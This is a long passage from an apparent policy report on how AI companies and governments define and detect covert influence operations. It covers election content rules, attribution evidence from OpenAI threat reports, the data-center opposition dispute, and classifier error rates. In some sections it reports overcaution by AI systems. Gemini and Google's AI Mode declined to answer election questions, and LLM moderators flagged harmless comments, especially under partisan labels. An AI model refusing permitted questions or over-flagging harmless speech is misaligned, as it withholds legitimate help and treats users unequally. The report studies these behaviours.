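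Anthropic has broadened its content rules in one respect. In 2024, its election section prohibited false or misleading information about voting, election security and candidates. The current list adds parties and policies. A wrong polling date is easy to recognize, but people who disagree about a policy routinely call each other's claims misleading. Anthropic's enforcement of this clause is worth watching for drift, because the clause leaves far more to judgment than the rules on fake personas do.

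Google's best-known restriction, introduced in 2024, limited the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer, starting in the United States and India. Field's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot* quotes the company as acting "out of an abundance of caution." Google later applied similar limits to the AI summaries in its search engine and to other products.

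By September 2026, Google had loosened its restriction on Gemini. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer questions about the midterms. A study found that nearly a third of the chatbots' voting answers were incomplete or outdated, which is a fair argument for Google's earlier caution.

However, Google's products did not all change together. In late October, for *Google's AI Mode Won't Say Who Won 2020 Election, but Gemini Will*, Katz (2026) tested both products and found that AI Mode, the chatbot built into Google's search engine, avoided naming the winner. In *Why Wouldn’t Google’s AI Mode Say Who Won the 2020 Election?*, Molloy (2026) collected reports that AI Mode answered normally for users who appeared to be in Canada, France and elsewhere. Google called the problem a technical gap, and Molloy pointed out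 that nobody outside the company could check this. The pattern would fit an election filter that Google applied by country. Such a filter restricts a subject, but its effect isn't neutral when one side disputes a settled answer.

Google's generative AI policy, as revised in December 2024, focuses on intent. It prohibits impersonating people and making misleading claims about democratic processes when the aim is to deceive. This protects a user who is honestly mistaken, provided Google can tell an honest mistake from an attempt to deceive.

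Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has long separated conduct from content in its work on influence operations. It removes what it calls "coordinated inauthentic behavior," meaning coordinated efforts to manipulate public debate in which fake accounts are central, and it has applied the rule to domestic networks. Its content rules have changed more. In January 2025, it announced the end of its American fact-checking program and allowed more speech about immigration and gender. The 2024 license for its Llama 3 models, which people can run on their own computers, restricts both conduct and content by forbidding users to pass off the models' output as human writing or to create or promote "disinformation."

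### A French mandate and a British one

Governments face the same choice when they set up units to look for influence operations. France created VIGINUM, which operates under the prime minister, by decree in July 2021. The decree confines its main task to operations that meet several conditions together:

- A foreign state or other foreign entity takes part, directly or indirectly.
- The operation spreads material deliberately, on a massive scale, and by artificial or automated means.
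- The material consists of factual allegations that are manifestly inaccurate or misleading.
- The allegations could harm the nation's fundamental interests.

The decree thus combines a speaker rule, a conduct rule and a content rule, and an operation falls under it only by breaking all three. A French citizen who repeats a Russian falsehood is not covered, and neither is a Russian broadcaster that states an unpopular opinion under its own name. VIGINUM works with publicly accessible material and cannot order a platform to remove anything. However, the word "indirectly" in its mandate could cover a weak foreign connection, and analysts often have to look at French citizens' posts before they can tell whether a foreigner is behind them.

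Britain's Counter Disinformation Unit, set up in 2019, covered misinformation as well as disinformation. Misinformation usually means false or misleading statements by people who believe them, so the unit was bound to look at ordinary citizens. During the pandemic it monitored discussion of COVID-19, with help from the AI company Logically, and referred some posts to social media platforms.

Records released in 2023, some obtained by the campaign group Big Brother Watch, showed that the unit's monitoring included domestic critics of the government, such as Carl Heneghan, an Oxford professor who questioned lockdown policy, and Molly Kingsley, who campaigned against school closures. The government replied that the unit tracked narratives rather than individuals, used public information, and left removal decisions to the platforms. This is a weak defense of the monitoring, because tracking a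 narrative means collecting the posts of people who express it. The records are stronger evidence that the unit monitored critics than that it silenced them.

The government renamed the unit the National Security Online Information Team, or NSOIT, in 2023. Changing the name does little unless the government also limits the subject matter. The French text is clearly the better model, but a decree states only what an agency is supposed to do. Britain's failure came to light through records of what its unit did. Anthropic's rule against using its models to identify content for censorship on a government's behalf would bear on this kind of work.

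### Is foreign origin a good reason to suppress speech?

VIGINUM's foreign requirement protects French citizens from investigation, but it doesn't justify suppressing foreign speech. American law has protected people who want to read foreign speech since *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal statute had allowed the Post Office to deliver mail it classed as "communist political propaganda" only if the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck the statute down because it violated addressees' rights and would deter them from receiving the material, especially if they held sensitive jobs.

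The case could be decided without considering the foreign sender's rights. In a concurring opinion, Justice William Brennan wrote that a marketplace of ideas would be barren if it "had only sellers and no buyers."

*Foreign Influence and the Immorality of Censorship* (Chauvin, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, builds on this decision. Critics of censorship usually argue that foreign propaganda has little effect and that governments struggle to distinguish it from domestic speech. Chauvin agrees with both points but thinks they leave out the listener's dignity. Chauvin argues that people develop their judgment by deciding what to read and believe, and that a government that removes foreign arguments treats them as unable to decide for themselves. Their interest in hearing an argument is the same whether it comes from a domestic politician or a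 foreign state.

This is a stronger argument than the one about effects, which would fail if a campaign were persuasive enough. But courts have not treated it as decisive. After Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app, a federal appeals court held that the law served First Amendment values by preventing China from manipulating American debate. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, relying mainly on the risk that China could collect users' data.

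The best reply to Chauvin is that covert foreign comments deceive their readers. Corliss Lamont, who brought the 1965 case, knew that the *Peking Review* came from China, but someone who reads a comment by an invented Ohioan does not know that it came from a Chinese contractor. The deception matters most when the comment reports personal experience. The strength of an argument that new data centers increase demand for power does not depend on who makes it, but "My bill doubled last year" is evidence only if the speaker exists and has a bill.

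Chauvin's principle is compatible with this reply. In *Meese v. Keene* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for people distributing foreign political propaganda, reasoning that they gave the public more information to judge it by. Chauvin approves of disclosure for the same reason and hopes that social media companies will label foreign operations instead of deleting them. So the two sides agree that readers should know who is speaking, and disagree mainly about what to do when speakers hide their identity.

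Labels are less useful to an AI company. Once a user copies a comment out of ChatGPT, OpenAI cannot attach a note about who asked for it. Watermarks can show that a model made an image, but not who paid for the campaign. An AI company that finds a fake persona can refuse to help, close the account or publish what it found. These responses are compatible with a right to hear foreign opinions, as long as the company acts because the persona is fake and would treat an American the same way.

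### A draft rule and four cases

The following rule tries to put this into practice:

*Users may not invent people, organizations or news outlets, or hide a sponsor, to mislead an audience about where a message comes from, who paid for it or how many people support it. This applies whatever the user's nationality or opinion. A pseudonym alone does not break the rule.*

A company would add a separate ban on false statements about when, where and how to vote. The table compares the draft with two cruder rules, one against anyone with ties to a foreign country and one against claims that appear in foreign propaganda.

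| Case | Does the draft rule stop it? | Does a ban on foreign ties stop it? | Does a ban on propaganda claims stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A citizen repeats a claim from foreign state media | No | Only if sharing counts as a tie | Yes |
| An exile group campaigns against its former government | Only if it hides a sponsor or invents supporters | Probably | Only if it repeats a listed claim |
| A domestic campaign uses fake personas | Yes | No | Only if it repeats a listed claim |
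| A candidate openly hires a foreign firm | No | Yes | Only if it repeats a listed claim |

Suppose the citizen has read on a Russian website that Ukraine resells American weapons, and asks a chatbot for help with a letter to a newspaper. The claim may be wrong, but the letter would come from a real person with a real opinion. Unlike a post office, the chatbot can also tell the writer what the evidence shows before the letter goes out. Under Anthropic's current wording, the result might depend on whether its staff considered the claim misleading information about a policy.

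The exile group is the hardest case. Iranian exiles in Los Angeles might run a news site under pseudonyms because their relatives are still in Iran. They write in Persian about Iranian politics and have contacts in the country, so to an investigator they may look much like an Iranian operation. Chauvin notes that several of the 152 web domains the Justice Department seized as Iranian propaganda in 2020 and 2021 apparently belonged to dissidents, refugees and religious minorities.

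The draft rule protects the exiles' pseudonyms but not a secret grant from a foreign government. Naming the source could put someone in danger, so a company might accept a general statement that the site receives foreign government money. If the exiles invented a dozen residents of Tehran to make their movement look larger, they would break the rule, even if their cause were sympathetic.

Domestic campaigns have already used fake personas. Democratic operatives used deceptive Facebook pages in Alabama's 2017 Senate race, partly to imitate Russian tactics. In 2020 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts run by Rally Forge, an American marketing firm that worked for the conservative group Turning Point USA. A rule aimed only at foreigners would have permitted both. OpenAI's ban on fake voter letters and Anthropic's ban on astroturfing (faking grassroots support) would cover either party.

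Finally, suppose a candidate for governor hires a Canadian advertising agency and reports the payments. The draft rule would not apply to the agency, because voters can see who is speaking and who paid, though election law separately limits how far foreigners may fund or direct an American campaign. OpenAI would refuse to write the agency's mass emails, as it would for an American agency, while Anthropic would generally allow them. If the agency started posting as satisfied voters from Ohio, the draft rule would apply, as it would to an agency in Columbus that did the same.

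## Establishing that an operation is foreign

A company can enforce a rule against fake personas without knowing which country their author lives in. It usually tries to find out anyway, because it may have closed its services to that country, and because other platforms and the public want to know who is behind a campaign. Attribution is a judgment, made with a stated level of confidence, about who runs an operation and from where. Investigators who get it wrong may accuse ordinary citizens of working for a foreign power.

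Finding an operator abroad does not establish that a government employs them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network that defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader whom police had arrested in Argentina. OpenAI judged that parts of the network very likely operated from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and it connected the Pakistani part to an operator for hire. It did not attribute the campaign to any state. Investigators therefore have to work out where the operators are, who employs them and who the employer's client is, usually with less evidence at each step.

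### The evidence investigators use

Investigators usually start with technical records. An internet address indicates roughly where a connection comes from, unless the user is connected through a VPN. Social media platforms sometimes reveal more. Facebook lists the countries from which people manage a page. For "El Horizonte," one of the pages in the Rudnev campaign, it listed Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan, but the page gave an editorial address in Argentina. An Argentine who had moved to Uruguay could run an honest news page from there, so the mismatch between the stated address and the managers' locations is more incriminating than the foreign location alone.

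Language and working hours can help locate an operation's users. OpenAI also found accounts writing emails for "Nimbus Hub Consulting," supposedly a Hong Kong company. The users were mostly active during business hours in mainland China, but Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore share that time zone. Their use of Simplified Chinese characters was more informative, because these are standard on the mainland, while people in Hong Kong typically use Traditional ones. Even this only suggests where the users came from, since many mainlanders live in Hong Kong.

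Operators can also change their habits once investigators have described them. In 2022 Meta reported that a Chinese network tended to post during the Chinese working day. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), the same network later asked ChatGPT for the best times to reach its audience.

Documents that operators upload can be much more revealing. In an operation OpenAI named "Sneer Review," a user had ChatGPT write a performance review that described how the team set up and maintained its fake accounts. OpenAI then found social media accounts behaving in much the same way. The match matters because people exaggerate in performance reviews, and contractors exaggerate to clients. Another user in the operation claimed to work for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI said it had no independent evidence of this.

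Investigators link accounts by looking for model-written text that someone later posted. The operation Sneer Review generated 220 comments attacking a Pakistani activist, and the TikTok video they were meant for displayed a total of 199 comments. That is far better evidence of a connection than a shared dislike of the activist would be. OpenAI also looked into "Dr Manuel Godsin," whose articles praising Russia had appeared on African news sites. It could not find the Norwegian doctorate that Godsin claimed, and his photograph matched one of a law student in St. Petersburg. These checks showed that Godsin was probably invented. Other evidence, including instructions in Russian that the user attributed to a manager, indicated that the operator was Russian.

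Finally, investigators say how sure they are. OpenAI wrote that some of the Rudnev activity "very likely" came from Pakistan, Armenia and Uruguay, and that other activity "likely" came from Argentina and Kazakhstan. American intelligence agencies share a standard in which "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80% and "very likely" means 80% to 95%. OpenAI's June 2026 report on the data center campaign gives no percentages for its terms, so readers cannot tell whether it uses the same scale.

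Doubt also accumulates when an attribution depends on several uncertain judgments. Suppose investigators are 80% sure that some accounts are in China, 80% sure that, if so, a particular company runs them, and 80% sure that, if it does, a government client ordered the work. The chance that all three are true is only about 51%. A headline that attributes the operation to "China" without the qualifiers may therefore rest on a conclusion that is barely more likely than not.

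### Why agreement is weak evidence

Suppose a platform has a million accounts and an operation runs 1,000 of them. Of the operation's accounts, 80% claim that data centers raise electricity bills, as do 20% of ordinary accounts.

| Accounts | Run by the operation | Ordinary | Chance that one belongs to the operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Those making the claim | 800 | 199,800 | 0.4% |
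| Those making the claim and showing a behavioral sign | 400 | About 200 | 67% |

Of the accounts that make the claim, 99.6% are ordinary accounts, so making it doesn't prove that an account belongs to the operation. The operation's accounts are four times as likely to make the claim, but ordinary accounts far outnumber them.

The last row adds an independent behavioral sign, such as asking a chatbot for comments in the voices of several invented Americans. The example assumes that 50% of the operation's accounts show this sign, compared with only 0.1% of ordinary accounts. The sign is therefore 500 times as common among the operation's accounts, so it provides most of the evidence. Without the claim, the sign would give a probability of about 33%.

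At a probability of 67%, about one account in three is still innocent. If investigators also found an independent sign that appears in 50% of the operation's accounts and 5% of ordinary ones, the probability would rise to about 95%.

These calculations assume the signs are independent, but real ones often aren't. Someone in mainland China who uses ChatGPT for any purpose probably writes in Simplified Chinese and needs a VPN, so counting these as two separate signs would exaggerate the evidence. The result also depends heavily on how common a sign is among ordinary accounts. If 1% of the ordinary accounts making the claim showed the sign, instead of 0.1%, the 67% would fall to about 17%.

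In the actual data center debate, a person's opinion may be even weaker evidence that their account belongs to the operation than the claim in the table. If 71% of ordinary accounts opposed local data centers, matching the Gallup poll, and all of the operation's accounts did too, an account expressing that view would have about a 0.14% chance of belonging to the operation.

Some operations also argue both sides of an issue. The Chinese network that asked about posting times, which OpenAI called "Uncle Spam," wrote comments for and against American tariffs. Sneer Review both praised and criticized the closure of the US Agency for International Development. If an operation divides its accounts evenly between two equally popular opinions, neither opinion helps identify it.

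A more distinctive message can be good evidence. If only 1 ordinary account in 10,000 had posted a particular false detail, and 80% of the operation's accounts had, an account posting it would have about an 89% chance of belonging to the operation. That figure would hold only until other people started repeating the detail.

### Hamilton 68

Researchers and journalists had an earlier dispute about this over Hamilton 68, an online dashboard that the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project of the German Marshall Fund think tank in Washington, launched in August 2017. The dashboard displayed the topics and hashtags that about 600 Twitter accounts were promoting. The alliance described the accounts as linked to Russian influence efforts but did not publish the list. News organizations still used the dashboard as evidence that "Russian bots" were behind various hashtags, including some popular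 with American conservatives.

Twitter's staff worked out which accounts were on the list and privately objected to it. In January 2023 the journalist Matt Taibbi published some of their emails and reported that the list contained 644 accounts, only 36 of them registered in Russia. Twitter's head of trust and safety, Yoel Roth, had written that the accounts were neither strongly Russian nor strongly bots, and had worried that the dashboard would make conservative conversations look like Russian ones.

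The alliance replied that it had never said all the accounts were bots or under Russian control. Its list had included openly pro-Russian users and people who repeated Russian themes, knowingly or not, and it blamed journalists for ignoring this. The figure of 36 does not show how many accounts were really Russian, because a competent operator would avoid registering in Russia.

But the main problem is that, by the alliance's own account, the list combined suspected operators with people who shared their themes, so nobody could use its trending topics to measure what Russia was doing. Because the list was secret, the people on it also could not object. The project's later version avoided most of the guesswork by following diplomats, state media and other accounts openly connected to governments.

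### What OpenAI's data center report established

The evidence in OpenAI's "Data Center Bandwagon" report is much better than a list of people who share an opinion. The users' VPNs and prompts in Simplified Chinese suggested where they were, and their requests suggested what they were doing. They asked for code to automate logging in to several platforms. One report they uploaded recommended building believable Facebook personas, keeping backup accounts and separating account activity so that the company would not notice coordination.

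The people using the same accounts also asked for insults aimed at Chinese dissidents. They posed as Chinese immigrants in the United States and urged a former Chinese police officer with a YouTube audience to talk about America's "dark side." The Ohio retiree who wants ten comments about electricity bills would have no reason to do any of this. OpenAI's attribution would have been almost as strong without the comments about electricity.

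There is less evidence about who ordered the work. OpenAI did not name the private Chinese company that it thought probably employed the operators, or explain how it had identified the company's government clients. It also did not say that a client had asked for the electricity comments. It said only that the activity "appears consistent with" a commercial ecosystem that supports the Chinese state's priorities.

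OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity, and it acknowledged that the debate was legitimate. But it also took a side in that debate by calling AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership." OpenAI's commercial interest in new data centers is a reason to check its evidence, but it doesn't make the evidence false. If the company had only wanted to discredit its critics, it would have had little reason to report that the campaign did badly.

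OpenAI's evidence is weaker where it writes about attacks on itself. It linked a second Chinese campaign, which had criticized American tariffs, to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so the company relied on other links. Some of the accounts had reposted the campaign's material, and accounts from both groups had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. OpenAI's conclusion that the accounts were "likely" part of the same network is reasonable, but outsiders should give it less weight than the uploaded work reports.

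### From foreign accounts to domestic opponents

Before OpenAI published its report, politicians and investors were already accusing data center opponents of having foreign support. In May 2026 Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the opposition was "not organic and local" and that some of the money behind it came from abroad. That month the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the cryptocurrency industry, published a report blaming the opposition on Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists.

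On June 4, Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and two colleagues asked FBI Director Kash Patel and the president's science and technology advisers for a briefing by June 18. They wanted to know how the administration was investigating foreign influence campaigns against AI and what it was doing about them. TechNet, a technology industry group, welcomed the request.

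The lawmakers relied on the Bitcoin Policy Institute and on Power The Future, a right-leaning energy group. Portuondo (2026) pointed out in *Republicans probe China's influence in data center opposition* that neither group had established direct coordination between a foreign government and a particular American campaign. They had found funding relationships, overlapping messages and what they called ideological alignment. Undisclosed foreign funding would be a good reason to investigate an organization, but treating overlapping messages as evidence would implicate many innocent people.

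A day later, industry groups gave examples of foreign accounts in Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026). A Facebook page called "Indiana Life," with 44,000 followers, operated from Bangladesh and repeatedly warned that data centers would harm the state. The page looks deceptive, though its owner may just have wanted an audience. Other accounts were in South Asia, Africa and Poland. None of the examples was in China, and some of the posts repeated accurate news stories. The groups admitted they could not say precisely how many posts China or its proxies had driven.

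The campaigners' best evidence was the local opposition to data centers. E&E News' *Powerful House Republican getting pressure on data centers back home* reported that two counties in Guthrie's district had passed one-year moratoriums on data centers. A third county had rejected a proposed data center after 3,000 people signed a petition. Hindi, writing for the University of Michigan, quoted the technology researcher Ben Green inviting doubters to meet residents at a town hall. Food & Water Watch, which was campaigning for moratoriums, attributed the opposition to rising energy bills and water use, and called the lawmakers' claims disingenuous. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR, "we haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments to influencers but thought China had no need for them.

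President Donald Trump said on the day of the House letter that he was "not worried" about Chinese funding, but Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, was. In a letter published on June 10, Cotton asked the Justice Department for a full investigation (Office of Sen. Cotton, 2026). He accepted that Americans had "valid concerns" about energy costs, but also cited a panel on AI risk hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders, who supports a moratorium on data centers, because two of its four members were "Chinese government affiliates." According to Gizmodo's *Republicans Claim Anti-Data Center Movement Is a Chinese Psy-Op*, the two panelists were professors and leading figures in their fields. Whatever their connections to the Chinese government, they were speaking openly at a public event, which is very different from running a fake American account.

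OpenAI published its report that same day. Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) predicted in *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes* that the report would fuel the Republicans' claims, and it soon did. On July 21, Representative Lance Gooden of Texas and five other House members asked the Justice Department to investigate advocacy groups. Their letter (Office of Rep. Gooden, 2026) cites OpenAI's report in its first footnote, to support a sentence about foreign-linked entities possibly "shaping these debates." The letter leaves out OpenAI's finding that the campaign had hardly reached anyone.

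Gooden and his colleagues also asked whether groups lobbying or campaigning on AI infrastructure should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The act requires people to register if they do political or certain other work at the order, request, direction or control of a foreign government, political party or other foreign principal. Agreeing with a foreign government isn't enough to require registration. OpenAI's report concerned people in China who pretended to be Americans and contained no evidence about whether any American group met this test.

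The strongest case for investigating American groups concerns Neville Roy Singham, an American businessman who lives in Shanghai and funds left-wing organizations. Cotton wrote that the groups Singham funds had opposed AI infrastructure for years, and that various investigations had identified the Chinese government as the ultimate source of the money. In late June, *China-based Marxist funding activism now under DOJ investigation* (Crozier, 2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that a grand jury was investigating a China-based funder of American activism. Gooden's letter identifies that funder as Singham. The investigation concerned funding for left-wing activism in general, and a grand jury investigation is not a finding of guilt.

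The writer Andy Masley, who supports economic growth and has little sympathy for the backlash, reviewed the evidence in August. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley (2026) concedes that groups connected to Singham, along with many angry residents, have helped block data centers in one or two places, but he considers the groups' effect tiny compared with that of local opposition.

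Masley also cites polling that helps to explain why people became suspicious. In August 2025, registered voters were evenly split on having a data center nearby. By the following May, 71% were opposed and only 21% in favor. A campaign with almost no engagement is a poor explanation for such a fast change. Singham's money might explain some of the organized protests, but a few fringe groups would have a much harder time changing the minds of voters across the country.

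By September, Trump's position had changed. *Feds Target AI Critics As “Foreign Agents”* (Klippenstein, 2026) quotes him as writing that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers and that only China was happy about it. The article also describes a Justice Department warning that people who further a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, may have to notify the government. The warning did not mention data centers, and Klippenstein inferred the connection. Later that month, the House Republicans Jason Smith and John Moolenaar urged the Internal Revenue Service to investigate nonprofits over the alleged Chinese campaign, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

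Lawmakers kept asking for investigations into who was behind the opposition, even though nobody appears to have published evidence that China directed a local campaign. On December 3, six months after the House letter, *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that Fallon, a Texas Republican who had also signed Gooden's letter, wanted an investigation into opposition to a $5 billion project in Maryland.

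OpenAI did not ask for any of this, but an AI company can expect people to cite its reports selectively. It could make selective citation harder by stating next to its main finding, in both the summary and the body, that it has no evidence against any domestic group. If investigators suspect a foreign funder, they can start with that funder's payments and instructions, as Colby's rule for the CIA would suggest, rather than with everyone who opposes a data center.

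### When the operation is domestic

Sometimes investigators find that a covert campaign comes from the country it is trying to influence. In 2025 OpenAI banned accounts that were writing comments about Philippine politics, mostly praising President Ferdinand "Bongbong" Marcos or criticizing Vice President Sara Duterte. The company connected the accounts to Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing firm in the Philippines, and named the operation "High Five."

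The users had ChatGPT analyze social media posts about political events and suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large numbers of comments on each theme, usually ten words or fewer. Dozens of TikTok accounts posted the comments under videos on five channels that the operation also ran. The commenting accounts had at most ten followers each and posted no videos of their own. The operation also generated several hundred comments for one news report on Facebook that received about 23,000 comments in total.

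The users also had ChatGPT write sales pitches that described the five channels and how they promoted Marcos's agenda. These pitches, along with ordinary marketing material for other customers, suggested that the users were a public relations firm with several clients. OpenAI referred to a "presumed" client without naming one, so its report is not evidence that Marcos or Marcos's staff paid for the work.

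OpenAI treated High Five much as it treated the foreign operations. It banned the accounts, publicly described their methods and rated their impact at the second-lowest of six levels because few real people had picked up the comments. The users then apparently tried several times to come back. OpenAI could act without finding a foreign connection because a rule against deceptive conduct covers fake supporters wherever they come from.

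A Philippine marketing firm accused in an American company's report could lose clients and become a target for one side in its own country's politics, while a contractor in China may hardly notice such an accusation. OpenAI did not publish its reasons for connecting the accounts to Comm&Sense. It should require stronger evidence to name a domestic firm than to ban its accounts, and give the firm a chance to respond before publication.

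If a company calls an operation foreign and later finds it is domestic, it should correct the attribution publicly and tell everyone who received the original claim. A ban on the accounts can stand if the personas were fake. If the company banned the accounts because it thought they were foreign, and they belong to real people speaking for themselves, it should restore them.

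## Setting a classifier's threshold and counting who is wrongly flagged

Investigators can study only a few accounts as closely as OpenAI studied the ones behind the data center campaign. A company with millions of users needs software to narrow the search, and the software will miss some operators and flag some innocent people.

Recall is the share of real violations that a classifier flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. People often confuse the last two, but a classifier can have a very low false positive rate and still be wrong almost every time it flags someone.

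Suppose people send a company's chatbot 10 million political requests, of which 1,000 come from influence operations. A classifier with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate catches 900 of those 1,000. It also wrongly flags about 50,000 of the other 9,999,000. The company could truthfully describe this classifier as 99.5% accurate, even though fewer than 2% of its flags are correct.

Suppose the requests come equally from two political camps, and the false positive rate is 0.4% for one and 0.6% for the other. The classifier wrongly flags about 20,000 requests from the first camp and 30,000 from the second. The overall rate is still 0.5%, so the company won't notice the difference unless it measures each camp separately.

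### Choosing what a flag leads to

The company chooses how high a classifier's score must be before it acts. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent users but lets more operators through. The following table uses invented figures for the same 10 million requests.

| Threshold | Operation requests caught | Innocent requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 900 | About 50,000 | 2% |
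| Medium | 700 | About 5,000 | 12% |
| High | 400 | About 500 | 44% |

A small change in the threshold can greatly change how many harmless comments are flagged. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, had GPT-4o rate the toxicity of comments from news websites on a scale of 1 to 5. Their sample included 28,619 harmless comments that contained no offensive words. With a threshold of 3, the model wrongly flagged 4,351 of them, or 15%. With a threshold of 4, it flagged 261, or less than 1%. Because all of these comments were harmless, the figures cannot be used to estimate how much real abuse the higher threshold would have missed.

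Raising the threshold also doesn't make the errors more even. If each camp's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, a threshold that cuts the first camp's false positive rate from 0.4% to 0.04% would cut the second camp's from 0.6% to about 0.066%. Far fewer people would be wrongly flagged, but the second camp's rate would be about 1.6 times the first's, up from 1.5.

The company can have people check the flags, but at three minutes each, the 51,000 flags from the low threshold would take about 2,500 hours. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they clear 95% of the innocent requests and confirm 90% of those from operations, they will correctly confirm 810 requests and wrongly confirm about 2,500. The review would also intrude on users' privacy, since employees would read political requests from about 50,000 innocent people.

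Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four language models as hate speech classifiers and found that sending reviewers only the low-confidence cases would work much better for some models than for others. One model, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, gave a confidence of at least 90% in 84% of the cases it got wrong, so reviewers would not have seen most of its errors.

A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken ban, so a company can reasonably issue warnings on weaker evidence. But telling 50,000 innocent people that their requests look suspicious could discourage some of them from writing about politics, and would also alert the operators.

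Judging whole accounts can help more. Suppose the 10 million requests come from a million accounts that send ten each, and 100 of these accounts belong to operations. The company acts only if the classifier flags at least three of an account's ten requests. If the errors were spread randomly across requests, only about 15 innocent accounts would reach three flags, while nearly all the operations' accounts would.

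Some people are wrongly flagged more often than others. An activist whose writing resembles automated text, for example, will be flagged repeatedly. If 1,000 such people had half their requests flagged, about 945 of them would reach three flags, and the overall false positive rate could still be 0.5%. Counting flags therefore protects people who are wrongly flagged once, but not those whom the classifier consistently misclassifies. To protect them, the company needs other evidence, such as the work reports that the Chinese operators in OpenAI's case uploaded.

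Clearer instructions also reduce errors. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), every model flagged fewer randomly chosen posts when it had detailed rules instead of bare labels. But models can follow details too literally. When Wang and Song supplied a definition of hate speech that did not list immigrants among the protected groups, one model missed more attacks on immigrants than before.

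### Studies of political bias in classifiers

Wang and colleagues also tested whether political labels affect false positives. They added a short introduction, such as "In a discussion about politics, a Republican commented," to 5,000 harmless comments and left the comments unchanged. The table shows the share that each model wrongly flagged as toxic.

| Speaker named in the introduction | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 |
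|---|---|---|---|
| "Someone" | 0.60% | 0.98% | 5.56% |
| "A Democrat" | 0.60% | 1.36% | 5.74% |
| "A Republican" | 0.76% | 2.14% | 6.62% |

All three models flagged more comments when the speaker was labeled a Republican. The difference was clearest for GPT-3.5, which flagged 107 of the 5,000 comments under the Republican label and 68 under the Democratic one. That ratio, about 1.6 to 1, is close to the one in the example of the two camps. The difference for GPT-4 was only eight comments.

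The researchers also prompted the models to write scenarios describing who had written various harmless comments and why. The scenarios for comments the models had wrongly flagged tended to involve debates, conspiracy theories and politics more than those for comments they had judged correctly. Although the researchers caution that the scenarios do not reliably explain the models' decisions, the scenarios suggest that a model may treat a comment as hostile partly because it associates the comment with political argument.

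This experiment isolates the effect of a party label, but a classifier seldom receives one. Republicans and Democrats also write different things, but the experiment did not vary the opinions in the comments. It used a single template and models that are now old.

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave political identities to the models doing the moderation. They had six open models answer a political questionnaire as thousands of invented people, and selected the characters with the most extreme results. The text models then played these characters while classifying 10,000 statements as hateful or not.

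Giving the models a character to play hardly changed their accuracy. The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was right 78.0% of the time without a character and 78.3% with one. But it flagged 36.7% of the statements when playing characters from the libertarian left and 31.5% when playing characters from the authoritarian right.

The differences were larger for 688 hateful statements about political groups. When Llama 3.1 70B played left-wing characters, it flagged 69.6% of the attacks on liberals and 55.5% of those on Republicans. When it played right-wing characters, it flagged 51.0% of the attacks on liberals and 68.0% of those on Republicans. In both roles, it flagged a larger share of the attacks on the character's own side. With a smaller Llama model, however, left-wing characters flagged more attacks on every group than right-wing characters did.

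These characters were extreme by design, and a company would be unlikely to tell its classifier to moderate as a Marxist would. All the political statements were hateful, so this part of the study measured which attacks the models missed, not which innocent people they flagged. The most useful result for a company is that accuracy can stay the same while the errors shift from one political side to the other.

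More recent work found a weaker effect. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with many differently worded prompts. Giving one model different political characters could move its score from −7.4 to +6.9 on a questionnaire's economic scale, which runs from −10 to +10. But the character's ideology had a much smaller effect on the average probability that the models assigned to a statement being hate speech, typically shifting it by no more than 14 percentage points and often by much less.

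However, those figures combine ten target groups, none of them a political party, so they may not show the pattern Civelli and colleagues found, in which left-wing and right-wing characters protected different people.

Even without political characters, classifiers disagree about what to flag. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models, which screen text for other AI systems. Two of them had an agreement score of 0.60, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The third, Llama Guard, scored only 0.34 and 0.30 with the other two. A company that switches guard models may therefore change whom it flags without changing its policy.

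All of these studies concern toxic, hateful or otherwise harmful text, and none tested a classifier for influence operations. They give companies good reason to check for political bias, but a company can't use them to predict which side its own classifier would treat worse.

### When one side breaks the rule more often

A company accused of bias may reply that it applied the same rule to everyone and one side broke it more often, and there is good evidence that this can happen. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) describes a study of 9,000 Twitter users that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. Before the 2020 election, half of the users had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the first group and 4.5% of the second.

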